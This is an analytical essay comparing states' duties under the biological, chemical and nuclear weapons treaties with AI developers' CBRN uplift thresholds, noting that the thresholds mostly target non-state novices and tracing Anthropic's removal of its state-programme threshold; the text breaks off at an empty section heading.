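# State obligations under weapons treaties and the non-state focus of AI uplift thresholds

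## Two systems of rules and the attackers they have in mind

Three treaties that bind states form the core of international law on weapons of mass destruction: the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT. Since 2023, companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have developed a second set of rules about the same weapons. Each company names levels of ability at which it says a model needs stronger protection against misuse. For weapons, those levels mostly depend on how much the model would help a private person or a small group with little scientific training.

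Under the treaties, legality depends on what a government does and for what purpose. A ministry may keep a pathogen to test vaccines, for example, but not to fill a warhead. A company's threshold depends on how much a model helps a particular kind of user, and purpose matters only in that this user is assumed to mean harm. A government that wants a weapon is therefore the central case for the treaties but a marginal one for most thresholds, while roughly the reverse is true of a terrorist with no government behind him. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 falls between the two systems because it obliges all states to keep these weapons out of private hands.

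### The three treaties

A treaty binds only the states that have accepted it, which are called states parties. It therefore matters which states have joined. It also matters whether anyone may inspect them for compliance.

The Biological Weapons Convention, the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) gives 189 states parties. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified, while Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have neither signed nor ratified. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also gives 189 states parties, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Biological weapons and health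 security threats* gives 190.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no standing body of inspectors, though a government that cheats still risks being caught by foreign intelligence services. The parties have agreed to submit yearly reports on such things as high-containment laboratories and biodefence programmes, and a support unit in Geneva serves their meetings. The arrangement costs little. UNODA estimates that Egypt would contribute 2,954 dollars if it joined. In December 2022, after some twenty years of standstill, the parties set up a group of experts to study, among other things, what a verification mechanism might look like, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Einigung auf Expertengruppe zur Stärkung der Biowaffenkonvention*. CBW Events, which reports on the Geneva meetings, recorded that by the summer of 2025 the chair had circulated a draft with "possible legally-binding measures"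 in its title. According to SIPRI, procedural deadlock at the end of that year kept the group from adopting a substantive final report.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997, according to the Arms Control Association. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the convention. It has an inspectorate, and an OPCW (2025) document describes a situation centre that supports inspectors in the field around the clock. The convention had 193 states parties when their annual conference opened on 23 November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. North Korea had not formally answered attempts to reach it when another OPCW (2025) document reported on efforts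 to widen membership.

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Unlike the other two treaties, it recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and bars all other parties from acquiring nuclear weapons. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists 191 parties, including North Korea, whose 2003 withdrawal is still in legal dispute. The nuclear-armed states India, Israel and Pakistan have not joined. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna carries out inspections under agreements with each state. Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia are the only parties without nuclear weapons that still lack a comprehensive agreement with the IAEA.

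The NPT has the most developed system of checks of the three treaties, and it is under visible strain. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reported that the May 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed text. In November, Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) covered a possible Iranian withdrawal. Iran's foreign ministry has since said that it has received no decision to withdraw and that the country remains a party, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

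The membership lists show that Israel is the only UN member that is not a full party to any of the three treaties. Few governments could therefore be considered free of treaty duties altogether. The treaties do not directly bind private persons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, explains that the chemical convention, for example, reaches them through the national laws that each party has to pass.

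### The developers' thresholds

The companies' rules are based on uplift, which is how much more a person or group can do with an AI model than without it. Suppose that 10% of science students can complete a laboratory task with textbooks and a search engine, and 25% can when they also have a model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. Professional microbiologists might succeed 95% of the time without a model, so no model could add more than five points. On a harder task, which the students fail even with a model, the professionals may gain more. Uplift therefore depends on the model, the user and the task, and a company has to decide which users it is worried about before it can measure uplift.

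A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer says that it needs stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that make a model harder to misuse or steal, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering questions and answers, checking who is opening an account, and guarding the model weights. (The IAEA uses the word differently, for its inspections and accounting of nuclear material.) Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's filters or account checks. Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

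Thresholds began as voluntary company policies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. The companies, rather than a treaty body or parliament, set the thresholds, tested their own models against them, and could revise the wording.

These policies nevertheless turned out similar. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, compared six of them as they stood in May 2025: those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its paper *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, most set their thresholds by capability rather than by training compute or an estimated probability of disaster. Capability is easier to measure than risk, according to the paper, and a better guide to risk than compute. In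 biology, the Forum found slight variations on one test: whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift".

Besides their levels for non-experts, several of the six policies had levels for trained scientists, and one of Anthropic's levels concerned "moderately resourced state programs". But the Frontier Model Forum reported full agreement only on measuring uplift for low-skilled actors. It also advised companies to treat crossing this threshold mainly as a reason for further assessment or more safeguards, because people who have the information may still lack a laboratory and materials. This advice is sound for a person working alone but less so for a government, which already has laboratories.

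A state that breaks one of the treaties wrongs the other parties, who may demand an explanation. When a model crosses a threshold, nobody has broken a rule. The company has learned something about what its product can do, and it owes the public whatever its own policy promised.

### How terrorism came into the field

The diplomats who negotiated the treaties had armies in mind. In 1972 the obvious danger was states with large stocks of chemical and nuclear weapons, and the text of the chemical convention was finished before any private group had killed anyone with a nerve agent.

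The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing thirteen by the usual count and injuring thousands. The group had university-trained scientists, a lot of money and its own premises. Japan's parliament passed a statute aimed specifically at making or possessing sarin only in the month after the subway attack, which suggests that until then lawmakers had hardly expected a private person to try.

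People have drawn two contrasting lessons from the case. The first is that a private group can make a weapon that the law had treated as the business of governments. The second is that money and scientific degrees are not enough. The movement's biological work went on for years and, so far as anyone knows, killed nobody, and on this view the group lacked the practical skill that people in laboratories teach one another. If a model could supply some of that skill, it would weaken an old barrier, which is much of the reason AI developers are interested in uplift. A single group's failure is weak evidence, though, and bad management or bad luck might also explain it.

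The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked aircraft and no prohibited weapon, yet they persuaded many governments that terrorists would kill as many people as they could. Within weeks, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and made seventeen others ill. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* recounts that President George W. Bush told the UN General Assembly in 2003 that his government would seek a Security Council resolution against the spread of such weapons to private hands, and that the Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. For its own purposes, the resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state in the activity concerned.

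The anthrax letters show why the definition depends on authority rather than employment. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence institute, who died in 2008 before any trial. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had government training and a government laboratory but was still a non-state actor, because no government had authorised the attack.

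Terrorism has since become part of the case for the treaties. UNODA now urges governments to join the biological convention partly so that "there will be fewer places where bioterrorists can act with impunity". The older worry about states remains. At the OPCW's conference in November 2026, the British delegation called Russia, itself a party to the chemical convention, the gravest threat to it. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the delegation cited a nerve agent attack on British soil in 2018 and the use of riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. Russia denies such accusations. The delegation also named non-state actors and artificial intelligence among the pressures on the convention.

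Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax case was an expert. Neither fits the low-skilled user the companies agree on. The non-expert threshold is therefore based on a forecast rather than on past attacks. The forecast, which may well be right, is that a model may come to replace the training that past attackers had to have themselves or find in recruits.

### Four example actors

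"State" and "non-state" are coarse labels, and much depends on cases near the border between them. Four invented actors make the differences easier to follow. The sums of money and staff numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real organisation.

| Actor | Budget | Staff | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The novice | About 5,000 dollars | One person with some undergraduate science | Private person under ordinary criminal law; a non-state actor |
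| The funded group | About 5 million dollars | A dozen people, four of them trained scientists | Private association whose members answer to criminal law; a non-state actor |
| The proxy | About 30 million dollars a year, most of it secretly from a ministry | Sixty employees, with a working commercial laboratory | A private company on paper, working for a government; its status is open to argument |
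| The state laboratory | About 200 million dollars a year | Several hundred, including specialists in every field it needs | Part of the government; its acts are the state's own acts |

The companies' shared threshold describes the novice. The funded group resembles Aum Shinrikyo and can hire the expertise that the novice lacks, so a model that greatly helps the novice may save the group only some time and one or two salaries. The state laboratory is part of a state weapons programme, the arms control term for a government's organised effort to develop, make or keep such weapons. If the government has joined the relevant treaty, it forbids this work outright, apart from the special position of the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT.

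The proxy is hard to classify. To its bank, its landlord and an AI company that sells it an account, it is an ordinary business with ordinary customers. Attribution is the legal test for whether the conduct of a person or company counts as the conduct of a state, and the ministry and the proxy have taken trouble to hide the evidence needed to apply it. The proxy's status under Resolution 1540 is also unclear, because the government behind it has given it authority, but authority to make a banned weapon may never be lawful.

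## What the treaties require of states, and how that reaches private persons

### A ban based on purpose

Under the general purpose criterion in the biological and chemical weapons conventions, whether an agent or chemical is legal depends on why a state holds it, regardless of the technology that produced it. The drafters used this criterion because a list of forbidden substances goes out of date whenever a chemist makes something new.

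Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention commits each party never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful ...". The ban applies whatever their origin or method of production, and it also covers weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. Purpose was part of the idea of a biological weapon even before the treaty. A United Nations legal commentary cites a 1970 definition, endorsed by the World Health Organization, that covered agents "intended for use in war".

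Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing, producing, acquiring, keeping, transferring and using chemical weapons, and Article II defines them. A toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement such as domestic riot control.

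Suppose the state laboratory makes two grams of a nerve agent to test gas masks. The convention allows this, within limits and under inspection. The government is in breach if the laboratory makes the same two grams to test a new shell, or if it makes five tonnes, because no mask programme could need that much. This is true whether a chemist or an AI model chose the substance. The parties to the biological convention agreed at their 2006 review conference that Article I applies to all relevant scientific and technological developments, in the life sciences and in other fields, so using AI does not make an unlawful state weapons programme lawful.

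The chemical convention's three schedules of chemicals largely determine what governments must declare and where inspectors go, but its ban also covers chemicals that are not listed. In OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of the organisation's scientific advisers points out that thousands of possible relatives of known warfare agents lie outside current controls, and that AI models can search among them. Such a substance might escape routine inspection, but a government that made it for a weapon would still break the convention. For example, Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled list, gained four entries in 2020, but a government that had loaded one of those chemicals into a shell in 2015 would already have been in breach.

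The law is less clear while the work is still on a computer. Neither convention bans research as such, and a file describing a toxin does not count as a toxin. But both ban development, and lawyers have long disagreed about where research ends and development begins. Design work that a government orders for a weapon looks like the start of development, so the better reading is that the ban already applies. The government could reply, however, that it was studying a threat to defend against it, as genuine biodefence programmes do.

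### What inspectors can see

Article VI of the chemical convention requires each party to make sure that toxic chemicals on its territory are used only for permitted purposes, and to declare certain facilities and open them to inspection. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the convention as both supervising and promoting the chemical industry. Inspections also cover defence laboratories. According to OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026), the secretariat submitted changes in February 2026 to the arrangement for inspecting an Australian defence site in Melbourne that works with Schedule 1 chemicals for protective purposes.

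Parties can also demand explanations from one another. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom used Article IX to request clarification from Russia, and the Council's chairperson forwarded the request. A separate OPCW team investigates who carried out particular attacks in Syria, and its investigations can take years. Its fifth report, which the secretariat circulated in January 2026, concerned an incident at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016.

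Under Article III of the NPT, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections to check that they do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. The inspectors measure and account for uranium and plutonium. They cannot detect warhead calculations this way, because the calculations involve no nuclear material. When the IAEA reported in December 2015 that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers some years earlier, it relied partly on information from other governments.

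The biological convention has no inspectors, so its parties may only consult one another or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. Russia complained in 2022 about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and its proposal for an investigation got two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions.

UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes an exercise by King's College London and VERTIC, a verification organisation, to work out what biological inspectors might look for if they existed. The researchers borrowed the IAEA's method of mapping the possible routes to a weapon and asking what an outsider could observe along each one. When they compared hypothetical biological programmes with the reports that governments already exchange, they found practical gaps.

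AI would make the observer's job harder because it can move part of the work from places inspectors know about to places they do not. The OPCW advisers discuss cloud laboratories, which are automated facilities where customers send instructions over the internet and the provider handles the materials. They cite the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, which counted 15 providers. The advisers warn that when customers combine these services with AI design software, authorities who monitor purchases of chemicals and equipment may get only a partial picture.

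They also suggest looking for digital signs, such as unusual patterns of queries on commercial platforms or anonymous access for sensitive requests. This could help catch the funded group, or the proxy if it is careless. It would do little against the state laboratory, which can run a model on its own computers and needs no commercial account. The treaties apply in full to that laboratory's work, but nothing in them would alert other governments to an AI model's role in it.

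### Whom a state may not help

The treaties also bar governments from helping others get the weapons. The wording of these clauses matters for AI because a model supplies advice and calculation rather than material. The table compares the biological clause, as printed in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, with the chemical clause in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty* and the nuclear clause in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

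| Clause | Who has the duty | To whom they may not transfer weapons | Whom they may not assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, Article III | Every party | "any recipient whatsoever" | "any State, group of States or international organization[s]" |
| Chemical, Article I | Every party | "anyone" | "anyone" |
| Nuclear, Article I | The five nuclear-weapon states | "any recipient whatsoever" | "any non-nuclear-weapon State" |

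Suppose a government trains a model to help with weapons and gives it to the funded group, which works in another country. This is a plain breach of the chemical convention, because the group falls under "anyone" and the ban on assisting "in any way" is broad enough to include software. India's national authority for the convention (NACWC) explains in *Information About the Convention* that a party may not aid prohibited activity by individuals, groups or another state.

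It is harder to say whether the biological convention covers the same gift. Article III uses its widest phrase, "any recipient whatsoever", only in the ban on transferring agents, toxins, weapons and equipment. On an ordinary reading, a general AI model is none of these, since "equipment" here means equipment designed to use biological agents for hostile purposes. The government has instead given assistance, and the words about assistance mention only states, groups of states and international organisations. A literal reader could conclude that Article III does not cover the case.

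The parties have leaned towards a broad reading. In 2006 their review conference reaffirmed that Article III was comprehensive enough to cover any recipient at the international, national or sub-national level. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* likewise summarises the article as a promise not to assist "anyone". A later agreement among all the parties about a treaty's meaning carries legal weight, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take it into account.

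Yet the 2006 statement uses the word "recipients", which the treaty uses for transfers, so it does not quite settle the question of assistance. Article IV partly settles it by obliging a government to prevent biological weapons work anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. A government could hardly claim to be preventing such work while helping with it. It remains doubtful whether the treaty covers non-material help to a private group abroad. Resolution 1540 later dealt directly with support for non-state actors.

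### The nuclear exception

The legality of germs and poisons depends on their purpose, but for nuclear weapons much depends on which country is involved. Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (2026) treats the special position of the five nuclear-weapon states as central to the NPT. Under Article II, all other parties promise not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek or receive help in making them.

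Articles I and II of the NPT do not bar the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from designing warheads, so a French or Chinese weapons laboratory may use an AI model to refine one without breaching either article. Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and critics argue that modernising an arsenal goes against it, but it does not ban design. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons does, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and have not accepted its restrictions.

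Whether a party without nuclear weapons has breached the treaty can depend on when "manufacture" begins. William Foster, who headed the American arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that building a prototype would count as manufacture, and so would making components useful only in a nuclear explosive. He added that evidence of a weapons purpose behind an activity would tend to show a breach. On his reading, AI-aided warhead calculations would count against such a state, especially if it was also collecting material for a warhead. Other lawyers think manufacture begins later and would require some hardware.

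The NPT's clause on assistance, Article I, also leaves some cases uncovered. It does not stop one nuclear-weapon state from helping another. The United States and the United Kingdom have cooperated on warheads under a 1958 agreement, and the NPT would not prevent an American AI company from working for British warhead designers. Article I also does not apply to a government without nuclear weapons that helps another government build a bomb. The government receiving the help breaks Article II, but the text has no matching prohibition for the government giving it.

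### From the state's duty to the private person

The novice is answerable to the police and courts of the country where he lives, and perhaps to those of his country of citizenship. The treaties apply to him only through national law, and they differ in how much national law they require states to have.

Article IV of the biological convention requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production and possession of biological weapons on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. It leaves the choice of means to each government and does not mention criminal law. The 2006 review conference called on parties to pass criminal laws and, where their constitutions allow, to extend them to what their citizens and companies do abroad.

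The chemical convention is stricter. Article VII requires each party to forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything that the convention forbids a state to do, and to make it a crime. Each party must also extend these criminal laws to its nationals anywhere in the world, though this duty covers only natural persons (human beings). If an engineer with a party's passport helps make a chemical weapon abroad, her country must be able to prosecute her. Her country may also choose to make her employer liable to prosecution for what the company did there, but the convention does not require this, even if the company has its headquarters in that country.

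The NPT has no comparable article. It affects private firms through the accounting rules that governments adopt for the IAEA, and through export licences. Article III bars every party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless inspections apply, but a general AI model is neither such material nor such equipment.

National laws often copy the treaty's wording but make the subject a person rather than a state. Kiribati's chemical weapons statute, available from the online Pacific law library PacLII, begins its list of offences with "Any person who, intentionally or recklessly". Pakistan's ordinance, reproduced by the human rights website Derechos, uses "No person shall". NACWC's *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law* shows that India took a more direct route and gave articles of the convention,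 including Article I, the force of law.

Small differences in drafting could matter to an AI company. The Kiribati offence includes helping another person "in any way", and recklessness is enough. A supplier who saw a serious risk that a customer was making a chemical weapon, and carried on, might be guilty without sharing the customer's aim. The same supplier would be harder to prosecute under a statute that requires intention. The Kiribati statute also binds the Republic, so a government ministry and a private novice are subject to the same prohibitions.

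### When a company acts for a state

A government cannot escape its treaty duties by getting a company to do the work. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules on this in its articles on state responsibility, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law, which binds states without any signature.

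Under Article 4 of the Commission's articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, including ministries, armed forces and government laboratories. An AI company might have a contract to host a model for a defence ministry and adapt it to the ministry's needs. If scientists employed by the ministry use that model to plan a forbidden weapon, they are acting for the state, whatever the company's legal status.

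Article 5 concerns bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that runs a prison. If a statute put the AI company in charge of licensing work with dangerous pathogens, the company's licensing decisions would count as acts of the state. An ordinary contract to supply software does not give the company that authority.

For most contractors, the relevant rule is Article 8, which covers private persons who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. If the company's engineers adapt the model for a biological weapon on the ministry's instructions, their work counts as the state's conduct. The same work done secretly for another customer would not count, even if the ministry provided nine tenths of the company's income.

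Courts have set a high standard for control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it declined to treat their abuses in general as American acts. It required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test, "overall control", for organised armed groups, but the International Court kept its own test in 2007.

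Article 11 deals with a state that adopts private conduct afterwards. The leading example is Iran, whose leaders endorsed the 1979 occupation of the American embassy in Tehran and decided to prolong it. A state would not adopt a company's conduct merely because a minister congratulated the company, but it probably would if it took over the company's weapon and declared the project its own.

The ministry pays the proxy through intermediaries and avoids giving orders in writing so that the proxy's work won't be attributed to the state under Article 8. If an accuser can prove the payments but not the instructions, a court that follows the Nicaragua judgment may well refuse to treat the proxy's work as the state's.

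The government may still be responsible, however. The ministry is a state organ, so paying the proxy is an act of the state regardless of the proxy's own status. The chemical convention bans helping "anyone" make a chemical weapon, and knowingly paying a company to make one counts as help. The accuser would have to show that the ministry knew what it was paying for, which is difficult, but would not have to show that it directed the laboratory's daily work.

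A state can also breach a duty to prevent private conduct that cannot be attributed to it. In its 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica massacre, the International Court of Justice found that Serbia was not responsible for committing genocide but had broken its duty to prevent it. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention also contains a duty to prevent, so a government that knew of a weapons laboratory on its territory and did nothing about it could be in breach even if nobody found a link between them.

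### What treaty meetings have said about AI

The most detailed treatment of AI by a treaty body comes from a group of 15 specialists from 14 states parties, who worked through 2025 as advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Their concerns about misuse resemble those of the AI developers. They write that publicly accessible software makes it more feasible for people with limited formal chemistry training to identify toxic chemicals. They want the OPCW to keep a list of companies that sell AI-based chemistry software, with special attention to products that anyone can use without identity checks. They accept that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

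Some of the advisers' warnings could also apply to governments. One concerns "sophisticated adversaries" who might design hazardous compounds that detection software would mistake for harmless ones, a description that seems to fit a state laboratory better than a novice. But the advisers kept to technical questions. OPCW's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presentation from April, leaves political considerations to the Director-General and the states parties. Those considerations surely include whether a particular government might use AI in a forbidden programme.

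Governments have so far tended to discuss these subjects separately. The OPCW council's agenda for March 2026 had separate headings for the threat from chemical weapons use, chemical terrorism and emerging technologies. Under the first, members argued about Russia and Syria. Eight delegations spoke on terrorism and eighteen on technologies. The official report of the technology debate records a briefing on the advisers' work and the names of the speakers.

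Among the speakers, India (2026) asked for human oversight, data security and attention to the cost of using AI in the secretariat's own work. The European Union (2026) welcomed the effort to map risks and opportunities, and offered money for more such mapping. Neither speech mentioned terrorists or state programmes. At the previous November's conference, South Korea had spoken in similarly general terms of the "dual nature of AI" (Republic of Korea, *The 30th Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, 2025).

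Parties to the biological convention have spent more time on how to get scientific advice than on its content. They have no equivalent of the OPCW's advisory board of 25 scientists. At their 2022 review conference, they decided to develop a mechanism for reviewing science and technology, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). In February 2024, experts from all five UN regional groups simulated a meeting of such a body in Trieste, with AI as the topic, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024).

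Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, the chair of the working group, mentioned reports of AI-designed viruses not previously seen in nature when he opened its August 2026 session, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). He saw new security challenges as well as opportunities for medicine, and warned that abilities might grow faster than governments' capacity to prevent misuse. In the remarks quoted, he did not say whether he meant misuse by terrorists or by states.

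Delegates spent the rest of the week on wording. By the end, they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report. The open points included the role of consensus, which the chair had postponed discussing, and parts of the text on verification, where the United States had raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair secured approval for a whole paragraph except the words "by consensus". Under the draft, the new mechanism would monitor and assess scientific developments and report to the parties through a review group. The working group's last session was due on 7–11 December 2026, and the annual meeting of states parties on 14–16 December.

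When people discussing the biological convention do connect AI with governments' conduct, they mostly mean using AI to check compliance. SIPRI records that the United States encouraged other countries at a UN General Assembly committee in 2025 to join an AI verification initiative. UNIDIR describes research in Hamburg on an AI model that looks for signs that someone has swapped the bacteria in an industrial process for a strain that makes a harmful agent. Such a model might one day help inspectors.

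The parties to the NPT could not agree on a text at their review conference in May 2026, so they adopted no common position on AI. Earlier statements by nuclear-weapon states were mainly about the decision to launch. France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed before the 2022 review conference to keeping humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control of such decisions in November 2024. Neither statement restricts the use of AI to design a warhead.

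## Whom the developers' thresholds describe

Governments can discuss AI and weapons without specifying the attacker, but a developer writing a threshold has to decide who might misuse the model, what money and training they have, which weapon they want and how much harm it could do. The developer also has to decide what it will do once a model can give that much help.

A company can change its threshold by changing only the attacker it describes. Replacing a science graduate with a team of virologists, for example, usually raises the threshold.

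### Seven developers compared

The table breaks down the chemical and biological thresholds of seven developers. Some also cover radiological and nuclear weapons (all four kinds together are abbreviated CBRN). Anthropic's entries come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026. Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections include classifiers, which screen questions and answers for dangerous content, and tighter security for the model weights. The other companies' texts date from 2025 and may have changed since; Anthropic alone issued five versions between February and July 2026.

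| Developer and text | Attacker and resources | Weapon and harm | Consequence for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons (July 2026) | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Chemical or biological, with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (July 2026) | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | New chemical or biological weapons, with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Extend such protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response |
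| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threats | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | An expert, or a model that runs the laboratory work itself | Highly dangerous new threats, among others | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | CBRN, with harm on a severe scale | Review of the safety case before release |
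| Meta (February 2025) | Low- and moderate-skilled actors for known weapons, high-skilled actors for the worst biological ones | Chemical and biological | No release at high risk, and a halt to development at critical risk |
| Amazon (February 2025) | A person who is not an expert in the subject | CBRN | No release without adequate safeguards |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | An actor who wants to develop and use such a weapon | CBRN, with risk rated from low to critical | No release until safeguards bring the risk down to medium |
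| xAI (August 2025) | Any malicious user | Mainly biological and chemical | The model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions |

None of these entries names a government as the attacker. OpenAI's "Critical" level and Meta's higher levels come closest because they assume an expert, and state laboratories employ experts. But the wording does not distinguish a government virologist from one who has joined a sect.

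xAI's rule differs from the others in that it concerns the model's behaviour and not its ability. A refusal rate is the same for the novice and for the state laboratory, so xAI has no need to choose between them. For the same reason, the rate shows nothing about how much the model could do for a laboratory that got past the refusals.

The developers in the table differ on nuclear weapons. Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft include them with the other weapons. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological risks as a subject for research but has set no threshold for them. Neither of Anthropic's weapons thresholds mentions nuclear weapons.

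Companies have also acted before they were sure that a model had reached a threshold. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice enough to meet that threshold.

### A state attacker at Anthropic

For almost eleven months, Anthropic's policy included a threshold for state weapons programs. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 31 March 2025, added this threshold, CBRN-4, above the one for people with basic technical backgrounds. A model would cross it by substantially uplifting the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)". Anthropic's examples of such uplift were designing new weapons, substantially speeding up existing processes and dramatically lowering technical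 barriers.

The second example fits governments particularly well. A ministry with competent scientists may not need a teacher, but it may still be glad to finish in two years instead of five.

It is less clear how much help would have counted. A blog commentary, *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), quotes a later description of the next safety level, ASL-4, as partly about raising a second-tier state's biological weapons programme to the standard of a first-tier one. The blogger objected that a model could then give a government significant help and still stay below the threshold. In November 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.5 had not crossed the CBRN-4 threshold.

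| | Version 2.1 (March 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Versions 3.3 and 3.4 (May and July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Threat actors, for example moderately resourced teams backed by experts | A well-resourced team |
| What the model must be able to do | Substantially uplift weapons development | Significantly help the attacker to make or obtain the weapon and deploy it | Take the place of scarce specialists, from design to deployment |
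| Weapons | CBRN | New chemical and biological weapons | New chemical and biological weapons |
| Harm | No level stated | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Anthropic's planned response | ASL-4 protections, which it had not yet specified | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over more uses | The same as in version 3.0 |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the references to state programmes and to radiological and nuclear weapons from its weapons thresholds. The nuclear omission matters most for governments, since no private group is known to have come close to building a nuclear weapon.

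Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite on the day it took effect. When it wrote the first policy, it had expected that some later safeguards, such as strong protection against misuse by state-level actors, would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve. It had hoped that governments would help by the time models were that capable, but they had moved slowly. Models also now passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high either. The company considered defining ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Instead, it separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

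These are reasons for promising less, but they do not explain why the description of the attacker changed, and Anthropic gave no separate reason for that in its announcement. The new layout would have made it easier to keep state programmes in. Since Anthropic no longer binds itself to its recommendations for the industry, it could have listed state programmes as a threshold and recommended what all developers together should do about them. In the company's defence, "threat actors" is a broad term that includes governments, and the expert-backed teams were only an example. On that reading, the policy still covers states, although they no longer have their own entry.

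### The test of scarce expertise

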